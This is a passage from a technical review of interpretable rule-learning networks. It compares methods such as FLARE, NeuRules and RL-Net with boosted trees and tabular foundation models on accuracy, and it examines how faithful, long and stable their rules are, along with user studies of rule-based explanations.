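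Xu and Vreeken prove that if $C$ is exactly zero and the data contain every relevant common cause, the difference inside the group is the causal effect of belonging to one population or receiving a treatment. In practice, DiffSub only makes $C$ small, and for continuous outcomes it compares averages instead of whole distributions. The penalty still reduced the error within the group from 3.77 to 1.73 on a benchmark with known treatment effects. An opaque model that estimates the effects directly had an error of 1.19.

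DiffSub can also compare the mistakes of two models. Xu and Vreeken trained a logistic regression and an opaque gradient-boosted tree ensemble to predict who earns a high income, then used DiffSub to search for people on whom the models' error rates differ. It found people without a doctorate whose capital gains lie between 2,609 and 95,725 dollars. The logistic regression misclassifies about 20 percent of these people, and the ensemble about 3 percent. A similar search could describe the cases in which the transformer in RUNES corrects the rules, but the event sequences would first have to be converted into a table of features.

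## Accuracy compared with opaque models

The main evidence on the accuracy of rule networks comes from the FLARE study of November 2026, in which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared their method with earlier rule learners and large tree ensembles on two collections of datasets. On one collection, FLARE came within about one point of the best ensembles, while the earlier differentiable rule learners trailed them by almost nine points or more. On the other, FLARE trailed the best ensembles by a wider margin. The main comparison omits the strongest opaque models now available.

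### The FLARE benchmark

The 42 datasets from OpenML-CC18 have 4 to 118 features and 2 to 11 classes. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave every method the same tuning budget of 30 settings or one hour for each of the five folds. They scored the methods by macro-F1, which is the unweighted mean of the classes' F1 scores, so a class with 20 cases counts as much as one with 2,000. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cases assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's cases that the model finds).

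All methods ran with default settings on the 38 classification tasks from TabArena, which have up to 100,000 training cases each. On the 30 tasks with two classes, the score is ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for random guessing).

CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost are opaque models that add up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A random forest averages many trees grown on random samples of the data. The comparison also includes other kinds of readable models. CART grows a single decision tree, RuleFit adds up linear terms and rules taken from tree ensembles, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up one learned curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features.

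| Model | CC18, macro-F1 | TabArena, ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 78.78 | 0.850 |
| LightGBM | 78.71 | 0.841 |
| XGBoost | 78.67 | 0.842 |
| EBM | 77.86 | 0.844 |
| Random forest | 77.80 | 0.828 |
| FLARE | 77.67 | 0.825 |
| RuleFit | 74.40 | 0.817 |
| Small FLARE | 74.00 | 0.794 |
| Logistic regression | 73.72 | 0.817 |
| CART | 73.48 | 0.668 |
| RRL | 69.99 | 0.767 |
| NeuRules | 65.83 | 0.739 |

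On CC18, CatBoost beats FLARE by more than half a point on 25 datasets and loses by that much on six. The difference between FLARE and the random forest is not statistically significant. RRL, the best of the earlier differentiable rule learners, scores 7.69 points below FLARE and does not beat it on any dataset. RRL does worse than even CART, a greedy method from 1984, though CART's tuned trees could be up to 32 levels deep, which is too deep to read.

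CatBoost has a lower error than FLARE on all 38 TabArena tasks. FLARE's AUC is 0.825, which means it ranks 17.5 percent of pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order, about a sixth more than CatBoost's 15 percent. On the eight tasks with more than two classes, the measure is log-loss, which depends on the probability given to the right class. FLARE's average log-loss is 0.348 and CatBoost's is 0.267, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.71 and 0.77. FLARE's default training may explain part of this difference, because it weights all classes as if they were equally common, which distorts the predicted probabilities.

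FLARE's CC18 scores are probably inflated, because Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez chose the mix of rules, the number of averaged models and the types of condition by comparing test scores on the same 42 datasets. The other methods did not have this advantage. TabArena influenced the design less, so it is the fairer test.

Readability alone does not explain FLARE's deficit. A person can plot each of an EBM's curves, yet EBM has a lower error than FLARE on 37 of the 38 TabArena tasks and comes within 0.006 of CatBoost's AUC. FLARE is also not clearly more accurate than logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. FLARE beats it on 21 TabArena tasks and loses on 17, a difference that could be due to chance, and the small FLARE has a lower AUC than logistic regression.

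### The lead of tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees as the most accurate models on TabArena. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance, mostly on artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the labelled cases as context to predict the others without further training. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the best version of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first among 89 methods in September and won 96 percent of the test splits against the strongest non-foundation model. The core model has 220 million parameters, so nobody can follow a prediction by reading it.

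The ranking has since changed again. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 99 methods as of October 31. Kumo-Tabular is first with an Elo rating of 1,957, and TabPFN-3.5 has 1,859. The scale assigns 1,000 to a random forest with default settings, and a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

FLARE has no official rating, but it won 19 TabArena tasks against the random forest and lost 19, which suggests a rating near 1,000. This estimate is rough because the ratings also include 13 regression tasks, which FLARE cannot do. A model rated 1,859 should beat one rated 1,000 in more than 99 percent of comparisons, counting every win equally regardless of margin.

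The makers of these models run many of the tests themselves, and some of them also help build the benchmarks. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced a harder benchmark, discloses that some of its authors maintain TabArena and some work with Prior Labs. These models also have a smaller lead on harder data. Prior Labs found that tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still did best on very large tables and on test cases from a later period or from a group missing in training, such as a new hospital. The FLARE study has no separate results for such cases.

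### Why NeuRules leads one ranking and trails in another

Xu and colleagues reached a very different result for NeuRules from the FLARE study, where only GradTree scored lower than NeuRules on CC18. On 22 two-class datasets with a limit of ten rules, they found that NeuRules had the best average F1 score, 0.79, and the best average rank of nine rule learners. The table compares these results with another ranking, from Soegeng and colleagues' tests of TT-Sparse. CLASSY is a search-based learner that looks for a rule list with a short description of both the rules and their errors.

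| Learner | Xu: weighted F1 | FLARE study: macro-F1, CC18 | FLARE study: AUC, TabArena | Soegeng: average rank of 9 by AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRules | 0.79 | 65.83 | 0.739 | 4.80 |
| RL-Net | 0.77 | 65.89 | 0.692 | 7.93 |
| CLASSY | 0.76 | 68.59 | 0.654 | 3.80 |
| RRL | 0.75 | 69.99 | 0.767 | 4.87 |
| RIPPER | 0.73 | 66.59 | 0.654 | – |
| DR-Net | 0.56 | 66.08 | 0.628 | – |

NeuRules ranks low on CC18, but its rank exaggerates the difference, because RIPPER, DR-Net, RL-Net and NeuRules are all within 0.8 points of one another. Still, the order differs from the one Xu and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the studies differ in several ways.

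Only seven of the 22 datasets in the main test by Xu and colleagues are also in CC18: Adult, Credit Screening, Diabetes, Electricity, German Credit, Phishing and QSAR. Car, which they used in their multi-class tests, is in CC18 too. All the datasets in the main test have two classes, while a third of the CC18 datasets (14 of 42) have more.

Xu and colleagues use weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, so a model can score well while ignoring a rare class. In their Juvenile dataset, 13 percent of the cases are positive, and a model that always predicts "negative" gets a weighted F1 of 0.80 but a macro-F1 of only 0.46. NeuRules may be particularly prone to ignoring rare classes because its coverage penalty discourages rules that decide few cases, which are the rules a rare class needs. In the FLARE study, the boosted trees and several other methods could give rare classes more weight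 in training, but the tuning ranges for NeuRules, RRL and the other earlier rule learners did not include this option.

AUC has a different bias, toward models that produce many distinct scores. A list of ten rules can produce at most ten different probabilities, so it often gives a positive and a negative case the same score, which counts as half an error. A sum of many rules produces far more distinct scores. In the TabArena test, CLASSY, RIPPER and DR-Net gave only classes rather than probabilities, which puts them at an even greater disadvantage.

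Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tuned the number of rules in NeuRules between 5 and 30. That is plenty for two classes, but for the dataset with 11 classes, even 30 rules average fewer than three per class. Xu and colleagues allowed five per class in their own tests with several classes.

Xu and colleagues tuned each method once, on five separate datasets, and used the resulting setting everywhere. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tuned each method again for every fold. This raised NeuRules from 63.96 to 65.83 on CC18 and DR-Net from 57.98 to 66.08, which put DR-Net ahead. Methods with the same time budget can also try different numbers of settings. One training run of RL-Net takes 334 seconds on the median dataset, so it can try about eleven settings in an hour, while XGBoost can easily try all 30.

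Some of the methods compared with NeuRules did not work properly in the tests by Xu and colleagues. RIPPER's accuracy on the Juvenile dataset is 0.13, the same as a model that predicts positive for every case. Without Juvenile, NeuRules' average lead over RIPPER shrinks from about 0.06 to 0.02. DR-Net's accuracy is below 0.5 on six datasets, so reversing its predictions there would have raised its accuracy.

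NeuRules does at least as well as RL-Net in all four columns, apart from a negligible difference on CC18. Whether it is better than RRL or CLASSY depends on the data and the measure.

NeuRules also outperforms RL-Net overall in Xu and colleagues' tests with several classes. On satellite images, NeuRules scores 0.81, RL-Net 0.68 and CLASSY 0.43. In the same order, the scores are 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 on Ecoli, and 0.55, 0.39 and 0.52 on Yeast. On Car, Iris and Penguins, at least one rival comes within 0.01 of NeuRules or beats it. The paper's averages of 0.88, 0.82 and 0.78 are correct only if Yeast is excluded. Across all six datasets, the averages are 0.83, 0.75 and 0.74.

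These results do not show how NeuRules compares with opaque models. The caption of the paper's accuracy table mentions XGBoost, but the table has no column for it.

### Accuracy against the number of rules

The full FLARE trains eight models with 120 rules each and merges them. Many of these 960 rules turn out to be the same, so about 269 different ones remain. The small FLARE is a single model that starts with 40 rules and keeps 33. The table shows how the macro-F1 on CC18 changes with size, using default settings throughout. (Tuning raises the full FLARE from 77.24 to 77.67.)

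| Models × rules in each | Different rules kept | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 20 | 18 | 72.04 |
| 1 × 40 (small FLARE) | 33 | 74.00 |
| 1 × 120 | 67 | 74.94 |
| 1 × 250 | 106 | 75.03 |
| 1 × 500 | 163 | 75.06 |
| 8 × 5 | 26 | 70.62 |
| 8 × 31 | 107 | 76.25 |
| 8 × 120 (full FLARE) | 269 | 77.24 |

The first few rules add the most accuracy. With 18 rules, FLARE is already 2 points above RRL and less than 7 points below CatBoost. Going from 33 rules to 269 adds another 3.24 points, a moderate gain for eight times as many rules to read.

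A single model hardly improves beyond 67 rules. Merging several models improves accuracy further, even with nearly the same number of rules. One model with 106 rules scores 75.03, while eight merged models with 107 rules in total score 76.25. As the earlier refitting experiments suggested, accuracy depends on more than the number of rules. But merging does not help very small models. Eight models with five rules each score more than 3 points below one model with 40 rules.

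Training the small FLARE with Gumbel-softmax instead of gradient grafting raises its score from 74.00 to 75.09 without adding rules. This makes it more accurate than RuleFit, which scores 74.40 with 378 rules.

Using fewer rules lowers AUC more on TabArena. The small FLARE, with 32 rules, has an AUC of 0.794, compared with 0.825 for the full version, with 311 rules.

Counting rules is a crude way to compare different kinds of model. A rule in the small FLARE has 1.4 conditions on average, but it gives points to every class, so with 11 classes it has 11 numbers. A rule in NeuRules predicts one class but has 7.85 conditions on average (the median is 4, but a few very long rules raise the mean). Ten rules of that average length contain about 79 conditions, more than the roughly 46 in the small FLARE's 33 rules.

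Xu and colleagues varied the maximum length of the rule lists from 10 to 30 rules. NeuRules scored higher than RL-Net, CLASSY and RIPPER at every limit, and CLASSY needed about three times as many rules to match its score.

### Small tables and large ones

Rules compare best with opaque models on small datasets. FLARE's average rank among the 20 methods in its study is 4.79 on datasets with up to 1,000 training cases and between 6.09 and 6.77 on larger ones.

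The same pattern is clearer in the results for TT-Sparse. Soegeng and colleagues compared it with TabM, an opaque deep network for tabular data, on the same datasets. The table gives the AUC for nine of the 14 two-class tasks and the total number of conditions in the rules.

| Dataset | TT-Sparse | Conditions | TabM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.792 | 54 | 0.733 | +0.059 |
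| Diabetes | 0.821 | 14 | 0.796 | +0.025 |
| Heart | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 | +0.007 |
| COMPAS | 0.730 | 9 | 0.731 | −0.001 |
| Income | 0.915 | 152 | 0.923 | −0.008 |
| Electricity | 0.882 | 99 | 0.967 | −0.084 |
| Jungle chess | 0.892 | 262 | 0.997 | −0.105 |
| Road safety | 0.776 | 236 | 0.885 | −0.109 |
| Covertype | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 | −0.125 |

On the heart data, eleven conditions are enough to match the deep network. The leads on German Credit and Diabetes may be partly luck, since scores on such small datasets vary a lot between runs. An opaque model can represent fine distinctions, but this helps little when it has only a few hundred cases to learn them from. Electricity has about 45,000 cases, which is enough. Over all 14 tasks, TabM leads by 0.03 on average. Soegeng and colleagues work for a company that sells TT-Sparse, but they also report its large losses at the bottom of the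 table, which suggests they didn't select only favorable results.

Adding conditions can recover part of the lost accuracy. On road safety, CLASSY reaches an AUC of 0.844 with 1,348 conditions. This closes more than half of the gap between TT-Sparse and TabM, but few people would read a model that long.

### Smooth boundaries and numerical predictions

As the earlier ratio example showed, rules with intervals can only approximate a sloping boundary in steps. Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a case is positive if the first is larger than the second, so the boundary is a diagonal line. If ten rules each cover one vertical strip of the square, with the best cut-off in each strip, they misclassify 2.5 percent of cases. In general, $k$ such rules misclassify $1/(4k)$ of cases, so halving the error takes twice as many rules.

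Jungle chess may be an example of this. The data describe each two-piece endgame with six numbers, and the outcome presumably depends on how the pieces stand relative to each other, which takes many rules to express.

The accuracy gap is more obvious when a model predicts a number. Soegeng and colleagues measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. On bicycle rentals, the best rule model (RuleFit) explains 74 percent and TabM 95 percent, so the rules leave about five times as much unexplained. On California house prices, TT-Sparse explains 71 percent and TabM 84 percent. But on abalone ages, TT-Sparse is within 2 percentage points of TabM, and on crime rates, RuleFit matches TabM.

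Yue and Jha (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression*, report that their logic gate networks matched or exceeded the accuracy of modern neural networks and classical methods on 15 regression datasets. Each network outputs a weighted sum of logical formulas, much like an additive rule model, but the formulas can be built from several layers of gates. The network can therefore represent more complicated boundaries than a short list of ANDs, but its formulas can be harder to read.

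### Many classes

When there are several classes, how much accuracy a rule model loses depends on how it combines its rules. On six such datasets for which Soegeng and colleagues report all four models, the average AUC is 0.968 for TabM, 0.964 for TT-Sparse, 0.922 for NeuRules and 0.832 for RL-Net. TT-Sparse adds up its rules, while NeuRules and RL-Net produce rule lists. Part of the lists' deficit comes from the metric, because tied scores lower AUC. But the same weakness appeared in macro-F1 on the bird and scene images in the previous section, where the losses were much larger because there were hundreds of classes.

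### Thousands of sparse features

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tested FLARE on graphs, in which cases are linked to each other. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are networks of scientific papers, and the task is to predict a paper's topic from its words and the papers it is linked to. EMOGI is a network of interacting proteins, and the task is to find genes that drive cancer. GCN and GAT are opaque graph neural networks, which pass information along the links. The scores for the paper networks are accuracy in percent. The score for EMOGI is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks the rare cancer genes near the top.

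| Model | EMOGI | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 76.21 | 76.60 | 57.00 | 78.03 |
| RuleFit | 73.23 | 72.67 | 59.07 | 77.13 |
| NeuRules | 56.67 | 18.67 | 7.83 | 18.70 |
| GCN | 74.41 | 81.70 | 70.87 | 79.07 |
| GAT | – | 83.27 | 71.40 | 77.77 |

FLARE is about as accurate as the graph networks on PubMed and more accurate than GCN on EMOGI, but it is about 14 points behind on Citeseer. Citeseer has 3,703 word features but only 120 papers with known topics for training, so most words occur in very few of the labelled papers. A rule depends on particular words and doesn't apply to papers that lack them, while a graph network can combine weak evidence from many words. PubMed has only 500 word features and three topics, which makes it easier to find words that apply widely.

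NeuRules fails on all three paper networks. On Cora and Citeseer it predicts almost only one topic.

### Recognising hand gestures by radar

Seifi and colleagues tested RL-Net on recognising five hand gestures from radar signals. The input for each gesture is five numbers: the hand's distance, speed, two angles and signal strength, averaged over ten frames. RL-Net reached an F1 score of about 90 percent with 56 conditions on average. MIRA, an older rule-based system, reached 79.7 percent, and an opaque recurrent network reached 95 percent.

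The original version of RL-Net scored 84 percent and used 240 conditions. Adding batch normalisation, which keeps the inputs to each rule's threshold on a stable scale, raised the score to 90 percent and cut the conditions to 75. A stronger penalty on length when choosing the final model removed another 19 conditions with almost no loss of accuracy.

Seifi and colleagues then adapted each system to six new users, with several hundred gestures from each. RL-Net's accuracy rose to 93 percent, with five rules and 27 conditions on average, while the recurrent network scored 90 percent and MIRA 95 percent. The recurrent network had to detect when a gesture was happening as well as recognise it, whereas RL-Net received only the frames that contained the gesture. Because the network's task was harder, its lower score does not show that rules are more accurate. MIRA's high score required people to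 adjust its rules by hand for each user.

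## Explainability compared with opaque models

An explanation can fail in several ways. The rules may not match what the model computes, or they may be too long to follow. They may give the right answers without describing how the data arose, or change with each training run. Even exact, short and stable rules may not help people make better decisions. Rule networks have a clear advantage over opaque models in giving explanations that match the model's computation, but the evidence on the other points is more mixed.

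### Rules that make the predictions themselves

After training, the printed NeuRules list is the model, so the two cannot differ. If a hospital kept the soft network for predictions and showed doctors only the list, the list and the network could differ because of the discretization gap, and the list would become a post-hoc explanation of the network.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the opaque model on every case could replace it. If the model is still needed, the explanation must be wrong on some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also disputes that opaque models are usually much more accurate on tabular data with meaningful features.

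Other researchers raise more practical complaints. Ji and colleagues write that explanations made after the fact often take a lot of computation and do not capture well how the model processes its inputs. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, point out that LIME is unstable. LIME explains a prediction by slightly changing the case many times and fitting a small linear model to the original model's outputs, so a different random sample of changes can produce a different explanation for the same case.

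SHAP avoids part of the problem, since its contributions add up exactly to the model's output for the case. But a doctor who learns that blood pressure contributed 0.2 to a patient's score doesn't know what the model would predict at a lower pressure. The doctor can read that directly from a rule with a cut-off at 151, provided they also know the other rules.

The main reply to Rudin is that explaining an opaque model afterwards keeps its accuracy. This matters little on the heart data, where eleven conditions matched a deep network, but it matters a lot on large tables such as Covertype, where the rules fell far behind. Explaining a model afterwards can also help when an opaque model is already in use and nobody can replace it, or when the original training data are gone.

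### How closely extracted rules follow a network

Some methods extract a complete set of rules from a trained network, which makes it possible to measure how often the rules and the network disagree. Fidelity is the share of cases in which they give the same answer.

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extract rules in three steps:

1. For each neuron in a chosen layer, find the activation threshold that best separates one class from the rest, and keep the most selective neurons for each class. "Neuron 12 is above 0.7" is then a condition.
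2. Record which of these conditions hold for each training case, and let a decision tree compress the patterns into a few rules.
3. Describe each neuron's condition in terms of the original inputs, for example with another decision tree.

The method was tested on small networks and four datasets. XOR is artificial, MB-ER and MB-HIST contain data on breast cancer patients, and MAGIC contains telescope signals. The second column of the table gives the accuracy of always predicting the larger class, calculated from the class sizes.

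| Dataset | Larger class, % | Fidelity, % | Accuracy of the rules, % | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | about 50 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| MB-ER | 76 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| MB-HIST | 91.3 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| MAGIC | 65 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

A fidelity of 90.8 percent means that the rules give a different answer from the network for about one telescope signal in eleven. The 92.0 percent fidelity on MB-HIST is less impressive than it looks, because only 8.7 percent of those patients have the rarer type of tumour. Always predicting the common type would be more accurate than the extracted rules. If the network seldom predicts the rare type, doing so would also give a fidelity of around 90 percent without explaining anything.

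On XOR, the correct answer depends on whether exactly one of two features is above one half. Two rules with two conditions each express this perfectly, but the set extracted from the network has about eleven rules with seven conditions each.

Rules extracted from a network can also replace it. The rules then make the predictions, so neither their fidelity to the network nor the network's accuracy matters any longer. On MAGIC, the extracted rules reach 84.6 percent accuracy. Xu and colleagues report 82 percent for NeuRules on the same data with at most ten rules, so the two methods have similar accuracy, although the test setups differ. No approach can combine the full accuracy of the opaque model with rules that always describe it correctly.

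Geng and colleagues also extracted rules from a transformer with 66 million parameters that sorts tweets into four emotions. The transformer is 80.59 percent accurate and the rules are 80.58 percent accurate, but similar accuracy does not show how often the two agree. Each is wrong on about 19.4 percent of the tweets, so they would disagree on 38.8 percent if they erred on entirely different tweets. The rules' fidelity, meaning the share of tweets on which they agree with the transformer, could therefore be anywhere from 61 to almost 100 percent.

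These rules also refer to neurons, so they have to be translated into words. To find out which words a neuron responds to, the method hides words and checks whether the neuron's condition changes. For sadness, it found "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare", among others. These words identify sad tweets with an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for an older emotion dictionary. They are therefore informative, but a list of words evidently leaves out much of what makes a tweet sad.

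### When the explanation is better than the model

NeuroRule, the method of Kodavanti and colleagues, learns rules that imitate a trained neural network. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of rule sets, changes and recombines them, and favours those whose predictions most often match the network's. The researchers tested NeuroRule on three medical datasets. They trained each network on patients with ordinary values and also tested it on patients with extreme values.

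The reported accuracies measure how often the rules match the true diagnoses, not how often they match the network (their fidelity), but they do limit what the fidelity can be. In one breast cancer test, the network was correct for all the ordinary patients and the rules were correct for 94.7 percent, so fidelity was 94.7 percent. Among patients with extreme values, the network was correct for 75.9 percent and the rules for 92.5 percent. The two must disagree on at least the difference, 16.6 percent of these patients, so fidelity is at most 83.4 percent.

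Kodavanti and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the rules captured general principles. The rules would improve on the network if they replaced it, but they are misleading as an explanation of it because they don't show its mistakes on the patients for whom it is least reliable. A doctor would therefore learn little from them about when to distrust the network.

Even high fidelity would not show that a rule reflects how the network reaches its predictions, because fidelity measures only whether their outputs agree. If older patients nearly always have higher blood pressure, a rule about age can agree with a network that uses blood pressure. The difference shows up only in patients whose blood pressure is unusual for their age, or when treatment lowers blood pressure.

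### How long the rules are

Xu and colleagues counted the conditions in the rules that seven learners found on their two-class datasets. SBRL, which was not in the earlier comparisons, uses Bayesian statistics to search for a rule list.

| Learner | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRules | 4 | 7.85 | 13.45 |
| RL-Net | 6 | 9.65 | 15.16 |
| DR-Net | 21 | 53.96 | 97.02 |
| CLASSY | 3 | 2.89 | 0.90 |
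| RIPPER | 2 | 1.94 | 1.37 |
| SBRL | 2 | 1.91 | 0.71 |
| CORELS | 2 | 1.83 | 0.86 |

NeuRules has the shortest rules of the three neural learners, but its rules are still about twice as long as those of the search-based learners at the median and about three to four times as long on average. A DR-Net rule with 54 conditions is readable only one condition at a time. The difference in length is partly due to the settings, because Xu and colleagues limited CLASSY and CORELS to five conditions per rule and SBRL to three. RIPPER keeps its rules short by pruning them.

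Xu and colleagues do not consider longer rules a weakness in themselves, because some datasets may require them, but a long rule can also contain conditions that do nothing. In the NeuroRule experiments, when the genetic algorithm rewarded only agreement with the network, the rule sets for one diabetes test averaged 103 conditions in total. When it also rewarded brevity, they averaged 5.8, and accuracy on ordinary patients went from 72.0 to 72.4 percent. On heart disease, the number of conditions fell from 132 to 7 and accuracy from 90.0 to 89.3 percent. Gradient descent may behave differently, but these results are a reason to try an explicit length penalty in NeuRules, which has none.

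The number of conditions per rule is also an underestimate of the work of reading a list. To confirm that the tenth rule decides a case, a reader has to find a false condition in each of the nine rules above it and check that every condition in the tenth is true. With four conditions per rule, this takes between 13 and 40 checks, compared with four when the first rule applies.

### Tracing one decision in FLARE

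FLARE's rules are much shorter, and most have a single condition, such as "sex is female". But they are harder to use than to read, because each rule can be partly true and no single rule determines the result.

The 27-year-old woman from the earlier example has a master's degree, has never married and works 40 hours a week. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez print all 35 rules of the model that predicts her income. Positive points count towards "at most 50,000 dollars" and negative points towards "more than 50,000".

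| Rule | Points | Truth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | – | – | −1.13 |
| Lives outside a family | 1.79 | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| Age is young | 1.13 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Education is postgraduate | −0.73 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
| Sex is female | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Age is young or younger, never married, and hours are fairly high or lower | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Hours are low or lower | 1.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
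| Age is young adult | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 28 other rules | – | at most 0.10 | 0.47 |

The contributions add up to 2.83, and the unrounded score is 2.85. A reader can check every step, but only with the exact ramps. They can't tell from the words "hours are low or lower" that a 40-hour week satisfies the condition to degree 0.19.

It is also difficult to say why the model gives this answer. Removing the largest contribution, 1.79, would still leave a score of 1.06 and the same prediction. If she married and the record listed her as a wife, she would lose the 1.79 points for living outside a family and the 0.80 from the rule about people who have never married, and the rule "relationship is wife" would subtract 0.64. The score would fall to −0.38, and the prediction would change to "more than 50,000". If she is white, a rule about well-educated married people would subtract a further 0.77.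 Marrying therefore affects up to four rules, and a reader who looked at only one of them would get the wrong answer.

Some of the rules are puzzling on their own. "Capital gain is high" adds 3.42 points for a low income, while "capital gain is very high" subtracts 3.94. A person halfway along the ramp between the two labels gets half of each effect, and these add up to only −0.26. Before drawing any conclusion, a reader would need to know which amounts the labels cover and how many people in the data have such gains.

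Still, printing the rules lets an analyst notice problems. One rule adds 0.58 points if "fnlwgt" is very low. This is the census bureau's weight for how many people a record represents, and it is hard to see why it should affect income. Another rule applies only to people from Scotland with little education and fairly high capital gains, a combination that is unlikely to be common. An analyst can delete both rules and measure whether accuracy falls. In an ensemble of hundreds of trees, the same patterns could be spread over many branches, where nobody would find them by reading.

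### Right answers without the right rules

Rules can describe a model faithfully yet omit many of the patterns in the data, which matters to someone reading them to learn about a disease. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tested a single FLARE model on the artificial tasks with planted conjunctions of ten concepts. Both it and the eight merged models predict perfectly, with or without search, but the single model contains far fewer of the planted conjunctions.

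| Version of FLARE | Conjunctions recovered with search | Conjunctions recovered without search |
|---|---|---|
| Eight merged models | 90% | 42% |
| Single model | 46% | 8% |

The single model without search thus predicts every class perfectly while containing only 8 percent of the rules that generated the data.

A model that adds up its rules' scores can compute a conjunction that none of the rules states. Suppose a class requires both concept A and concept B, and the score starts at −1.5 and gains one point for each concept present. The score is 0.5 if both are present, −0.5 if only one is, and −1.5 if neither is, so it is positive exactly when A AND B is true. Someone reading the model's only two rules, "A adds a point" and "B adds a point", could easily conclude that each concept matters on its own, although in the data neither has any effect without the other.

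Even the 42 percent is due in large part to luck. The ten concepts, each present or absent, allow 180 pairs of conditions, and the eight merged models begin with 160 random rules of up to two conditions. If all 160 had two conditions, any given pair would have a 59 percent chance of appearing among them. The recovery rates also don't measure the other rules in the model. A reader still can't tell which of a merged model's many rules are the planted ones, even when its recovery rate is 90 percent.

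Rule lists cannot add up evidence in this way, but they can still substitute other rules for the true ones. A rule with a missing condition can still be right if an earlier rule in the list has already dealt with the exceptions. RULES, the network for event sequences, likewise replaced some planted rules with shorter ones. Accuracy on test data is enough to reject a bad set of rules but not to confirm that a good one describes the real mechanism.

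### Training the same learner twice

If several sets of rules predict equally well, chance can decide which one a learner finds, because training starts from random values and the training cases are only a sample. A doctor who sees the rule "blood pressure below 151" in one run and a rule about age in the next has good reason to doubt that either is a fact about the disease.

FLARE's average score on the 42 CC18 datasets varies by only 0.11 points between random seeds, but the rules it learns could still differ from seed to seed. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez state that they did not measure the stability of the rules.

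According to the reported model sizes, a single model trained with 120 rules ends up with 67 different ones on average. Eight such models therefore contain about 538 rules, counting repeats. Merging them gives 269 different rules, so by a rough estimate each rule appears in only two of the eight models on average.

This probably overstates how stable independent training runs would be, because seven of the eight models reuse the age labels and other divisions that the first one learned. Some overlap between models is also almost unavoidable on datasets with few features. With four continuous features, FLARE has only 68 possible one-condition rules, counting conditions such as "young or younger".

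Counting exact matches can make rules look less stable than they are. "Young" and "young or younger" are different rules, but they classify most people the same way. The problem is worse for NeuRules because its cut-offs can take any value. "Blood pressure below 151" and "blood pressure below 149" would count as different rules, although they differ only for patients whose blood pressure is between the two values.

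A fairer comparison would look at which patients each rule applies to. If one rule applies to 100 patients, the other to 90, and both to 85, then 105 patients satisfy at least one rule, and the overlap is 85/105, or 81 percent. For a rule list, the comparison would also have to include which patients each rule decides after the rules above it have been applied. Repeating this over ten training runs would show which rules a reader can rely on.

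### What user studies have found

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two ways of explaining a small neural network. One group of participants saw a decision tree, whose branches are if-then rules. Another saw the weights of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A third group saw both. The 340 participants completed 27,600 trials on two datasets, one about wine quality and the other about whether mushrooms are edible. Each case had six features.

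Participants had to predict the network's answer in one task and, in a harder one, change one feature so that the answer would change. Neither explanation was better overall. Weights helped more with the wines, where the features act roughly linearly, and rules helped more with the mushrooms, where they do not. This resembles the accuracy results, in which rules did poorly on sloping boundaries.

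Participants also did significantly worse when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, a difference that did not appear with weights. A doctor may therefore do well with the list of rules on the desk but struggle if expected to memorize it.

Readers of a FLARE model need both skills, because they have to check rules and add up points. In the same study, when values were larger, participants who tried to estimate the sum did worse than those who just looked for the most influential features. Readers of a FLARE model may also be tempted to look only for the most influential features, but that shortcut would have failed in the marriage example.

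Earlier experiments also had conflicting results. Rawshan and colleagues cite one in which rules made people's predictions more precise and took less effort, another in which weights worked better, and a large one in which decision trees were easier to interpret than logistic regression. The tasks and datasets differed, so the results don't show that any one format is best overall.

People may also like an explanation even if it doesn't change what they do. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants judged predictions about business processes. Rule-based explanations got the highest average ratings for satisfaction (3.80) and ease of understanding (3.61), but they had no significant effect on how often participants agreed with the system or how confident they were in their decisions.

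In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation based on examples, feature contributions, rules or counterfactuals. A counterfactual describes a change that would lead to a different answer, such as a higher income. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable but made more accurate decisions with them. Rating how clear an explanation seems is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how it affects people's decisions.

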